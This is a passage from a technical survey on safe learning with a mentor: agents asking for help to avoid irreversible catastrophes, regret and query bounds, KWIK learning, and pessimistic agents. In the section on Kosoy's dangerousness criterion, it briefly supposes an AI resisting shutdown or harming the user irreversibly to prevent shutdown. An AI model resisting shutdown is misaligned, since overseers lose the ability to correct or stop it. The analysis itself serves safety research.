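For example, a doctor might give a drug whenever a reading exceeds some threshold. The class of such threshold rules has finite VC dimension, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep choosing readings in the gap where the threshold might still lie. Smoothness prevents the adversary from concentrating all the readings in that gap.

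For two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give each policy the same weight.
2. In each round, ask the mentor with a small probability p, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. Otherwise, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it proposes.
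3. Among the stored answers, find the nearest input for which the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If that input is farther away than a set threshold, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and store the answer.
5. If it is closer, take the proposed action.

The weights come from Hedge, a standard method that limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor. The distance check limits the harm of each disagreement, because an action the mentor took at distance r adds at most L · r to the risk. For inputs with n features, the threshold is T^(−2/(2n+1)), and the number of mistakes is of order T^(1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithms and factors that do not depend on T. Multiplying the two gives a total added risk of order T^(−1/(2n+1)).

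With one feature and a million rounds, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, and each adds at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, for a total of 1%. Over a billion rounds it makes about 1,000 mistakes, but the threshold is so much tighter that the total falls to 0.1%. The full bounds are

regret = O( (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T )

queries = O( T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · [ (d/σ) · log T + D^n ] )

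where d is the VC or Littlestone dimension and D is the largest distance between two inputs. (The factor 1/σ applies only in the smooth case.)

The proof uses the learnable class to limit the number of mistakes and local generalization to limit the harm from each one. Without local generalization, any departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that even with smooth inputs and finite VC dimension, the agent can do this only by asking for help constantly.

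### From survival to high reward

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where each action affects which situations come next. As in policy regret, the mentor starts in the same situation as the agent and then follows a separate path, so if the agent falls into a trap that the mentor avoids, its regret includes all the reward it can no longer earn.

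Under this definition, sublinear regret limits irreparable harm. An agent that has probability p of losing everything in the first round has regret of about pT, so its regret can be sublinear only if p goes to zero as T grows. The protection is weaker toward the end of the run, when little reward is left to lose.

The proof has three steps. The first converts any method that learns from feedback in every round into one that learns from about k randomly timed queries. The second adds the distance check, which turns a limit on mistakes into a limit on catastrophic risk. The third shows that if the total added risk is at most R under every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalization, the shortfall in reward is at most (T + 1) · R. This holds because the agent never observes risk and so behaves the same way under every pattern, which lets the analyst count any departure from the situations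 the mentor would reach as a "catastrophe". Each departure lowers the reward by at most 1 point in each remaining round.

The table gives the rates for a million rounds, without constants and logarithms.

| Features | Added risk, 2024 algorithm | Queries, 2024 algorithm | Added risk, 2025 algorithm | Queries, 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 | 3% | 32,000 |
| 2 | 6% | 251,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
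| 10 | 52% | 720,000 | 53% | 534,000 |

The 2025 algorithm's shortfall in reward is of the same order as its number of queries. With ten features, either algorithm would ask the mentor in more than half the rounds and still have about an even chance of catastrophe. Lowering the added risk to 1% would take at least 10⁴² rounds. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are barely sublinear with many features. They suggest that starting with recorded demonstrations could help, since the agent would not have to cover the whole input space with its own queries.

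The algorithm also requires the horizon T as an input. When T is unknown, the usual remedy is to run the algorithm in blocks, doubling the horizon at each restart. But the algorithm is less cautious in the early blocks, which add a fixed amount of risk however long the system runs. With one feature, the bounds for all the blocks add up to about six times the bound for the first, so a developer who doesn't know how long a system will run should plan a long first block.

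### Checking an action or admitting ignorance

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier suggested a bandit that checks risky actions before taking them. A catastrophe causes a loss of 1/τ, where τ might be 10⁻²⁰, so an ordinary regret bound would contain a factor of 10²⁰. The learner can give up a round's payoff to find out the reward and risk of the arm it has chosen. It also caps each expected loss at some value z, which keeps the numbers in its calculations small.

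The cap is safe because the learner checks riskier actions more often, and always checks an action whose expected loss exceeds z. The capped loss therefore equals the real loss for every action it takes without a check. With z = T^(1/6), regret and the number of checks are both of order T^(5/6), however large the loss from a catastrophe. Over a million rounds, that is about 100,000 checks. With τ = 10⁻²⁰, every unchecked action has a risk below 10⁻¹⁹, and their combined risk is below 10⁻¹³.

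However, the learner needs risk estimates that are never too low and, in total, only slightly too high. It also needs an arm that carries no risk. The method therefore assumes that someone can recognize a dangerous action before anyone tries it, which is the hardest part of the problem. Producing the risk estimates might require a lot of data from simulations or human operators.

A learner could instead refuse to guess. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning, in which the learner must either predict the answer to within ε or say "I don't know" and then observe an outcome. A run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" responses must stay below a fixed limit.

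"Knows What It Knows" gives the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain other regular is there to prevent it. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner keeps every pair that fits the nights it has observed. It predicts whether there will be a fight only when all the remaining pairs agree, and otherwise says "I don't know" and observes what happens. Each such observation rules out at least one pair, so it says "I don't know" at most 89 times.

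Never guessing can force a learner to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if every relevant condition holds, and the learner has to find out which of 40 conditions are relevant. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, but a KWIK learner, which never guesses, may have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners between these extremes. The algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell is also a compromise: it allows mistakes but keeps the damage from each one small.

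Admitting ignorance also does not make a learner safe unless it then asks for help or waits. Li, Littman and Walsh suggest that a bandit learner with two arms should choose an unknown arm whenever there is one, but it must not do this if that arm might be fatal.

### Reasoning about every possible world

Kosoy's own proposal uses a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The agent regularly draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and follows the best policy under it. But it defers to the advisor if any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the planned action. The advisor never enters traps, so an action the advisor would sometimes take cannot lead to one. The agent also drops hypotheses that become too improbable, which creates a small risk of dropping the true one.

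The advisor must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action in every situation. An agent can therefore learn to do much better than a mediocre advisor, whereas the agents of Plaut, Zhu and Russell only have to match their mentor. For an agent that plans about T rounds ahead, regret is of order T^(3/4) and the number of delegations is typically of order T^(1/4). For a million rounds, that would be about 32,000 points of regret and 32 delegations.

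These figures leave out large factors. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, the advisor chooses the best action 10% of the time, and recoverable mistakes cost about one round's reward. Even if the unspecified constant in the theorem is 1, the regret bound rules out nothing until the agent plans about 55 million rounds ahead. The theorem also requires a finite number of situations, so an agent that runs for long enough can learn about each one separately.

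*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinitely many hypotheses and situations that never repeat. Its agent selects its most probable models of the world, in order, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It defers to a mentor if the mentor seems likely to do better, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

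They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking goes to zero. They also prove that it probably never causes an unprecedented event. For any event E that is simple enough to compute, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the prior probability, relative to the true model, of a "twin" that is identical until E happens and predicts zero reward from then on. No observation before E can distinguish the two, so their relative probability stays the same. While the agent still considers the twin, any policy that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

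Nobody has to describe the event in advance, which is a major advantage over filters and penalties. But if c and w are both 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 99.999999%. The theorem also applies to good events, so an agent this cautious would probably not be the first to try a new cure. It can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways, such as learning to favor the better action when the mentor flips a coin between one worth 1 and another worth 1/2. Cohen and Hutter give no finite-time bound on performance, and the agent can be computed only with very simple models.

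Both proposals assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy later proposed a criterion called dangerousness for cases where this assumption fails. It compares two courses of action up to some observable event S. In one, people follow a safe baseline policy until S and then switch to the best policy according to the user's beliefs. In the other, the AI system acts until S, and then the same switch takes place. Dangerousness is the expected utility of the first course minus that of the second. If it is zero or less for every S, running the system leaves people no worse off than not running it.

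The switch at S is meant to catch a system that does no immediate harm but destroys opportunities that a better system could have used later. An assistant that deleted the only copy of a patient's records would have high dangerousness, because even the best policy could not bring them back. Briefly resisting a shutdown would add little to dangerousness, but doing something irreversible to the user to prevent the shutdown would add a lot.

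Kosoy argued that a system might meet this criterion by testing its predictions of the user's answers on randomly chosen questions and following the baseline whenever it can't predict them reliably. But Kosoy also pointed out that if people can change their minds after hearing a rebuttal, no number of tests can prove that a persuasive rebuttal does not exist.

### When the assumptions fail

An agent that learns from a mentor inherits the mentor's mistakes. If a mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, the mentor has only a 37% chance of getting through a million rounds without one, and so does an agent with zero regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell reply that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses for which no such mentor exists. They also assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, although a real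 person may answer the 100,000th question less carefully than the first.

The agent must also be able to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Two help-desk customers might describe almost the same problem when only one of them has backups. If the descriptions are 0.01 apart and copying the reply from one to the other would certainly erase the files, L is at least 100, which multiplies the bound on added risk by 100. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues respond that a better description would place such cases far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances. But their algorithm has to measure those distances perfectly, and they acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem.

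Language models have been unreliable at assessing their own knowledge. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best models misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five. Newer models may do better, and judging competence is a somewhat different task from measuring distance. Still, the theorem does not allow for any missed warnings. In the one-feature example, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, and only the distance check prevents any of them from being fatal.

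Assuming that the policy class is known is a form of realizability, with the weaknesses described in an earlier section. The assumption is also hard to use, because the 2024 algorithm has to keep a weight for each policy on a list. For a class of VC dimension 10, one feature and a million rounds, the upper bound on the list's size is about 10⁵⁶ policies.

Finally, someone has to answer the agent's questions while it waits. At the 2025 rate with one feature, an assistant that handled 100 million prompts a day with one-day horizons would ask about a million questions a day. Answering them at one minute each would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days. With ten features, it would take about 90,000 people.

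*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no mentor. In each round, the agent can abstain for a payoff of zero or follow a baseline policy whose payoff is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad. The agent experiments only on inputs familiar enough that an error cannot be catastrophic. If every input is very unfamiliar, the agent cannot explore safely, and sublinear regret is impossible. Abstaining must also be safe, as it usually is for a chatbot but not for a car at full speed.

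### Can comparisons replace demonstrations?

The mentors in these models show the agent what to do, while the raters in RLHF choose between two options. Such comparisons can be an efficient source of advice. The algorithm in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) keeps every preference function that fits the answers so far and queries an expert only when those functions disagree about the best arm. If the best arm beats all others by a margin of at least Δ, regret is of order d/Δ and the number of queries is of order d²/Δ², where d is the eluder dimension. Both depend on T only through logarithms.

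The analysis also covers tasks with several steps, in which the expert compares actions by how well things would go if the expert took over afterward. The agent can outperform the expert because it learns which action is best at each step, even if the expert would have chosen another. This is an advantage over learning from demonstrations when people can recognize a good action more easily than they can produce one.

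But the method offers no protection against fatal actions. In the version for several steps, the agent takes one of the two compared actions at random, regardless of the expert's answer, so when one of them is fatal, it takes that one half the time. Even if the agent took the preferred action instead, it would still choose the fatal one at least 27% of the time. This is because Sekhari and colleagues limit preference strengths to between −1 and 1, so under the logistic function the expert prefers the better action in at most 73% of comparisons. If the errors were independent, the agent could reduce the risk to one in a million by asking about 95 times before acting and following the majority, but a rater who misunderstands the danger will probably make the same mistake each time.

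The winner of a perfectly reliable comparison can still be unsafe. If half of all actions are fatal and the agent proposes two at random, both are fatal about a quarter of the time. A mentor who demonstrates an action can choose from all of them. With only two possible actions, a reliable comparison is as good as a demonstration, so the algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell could use comparisons without modification. With more actions, the agent could compare them in a knockout tournament before acting. Five draft replies would take four comparisons, but a language model has far too many possible responses to compare them all this way.

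The agent could also compare each new action with a known safe one, such as refusing to answer, and act only if the expert preferred the new action. This would supply the absolute standard that comparisons lack, but the expert would have to recognize danger in actions the agent proposed. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never happen to take those actions. Demonstrations are safer in such cases because the mentor does not have to evaluate the agent's proposals.

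Recent work on preferences has focused on reducing the number of trials. *UBP2* (2026) is designed partly for environments where trials are costly or risky. Its agent learns a model of the environment and a reward function from comparisons, then plans with simulated sequences of actions so that it needs fewer real ones. The agent takes risks less often as a result, but this doesn't make any particular trial safe. There seems to be no published theorem that guarantees subconstant regret from comparisons alone.
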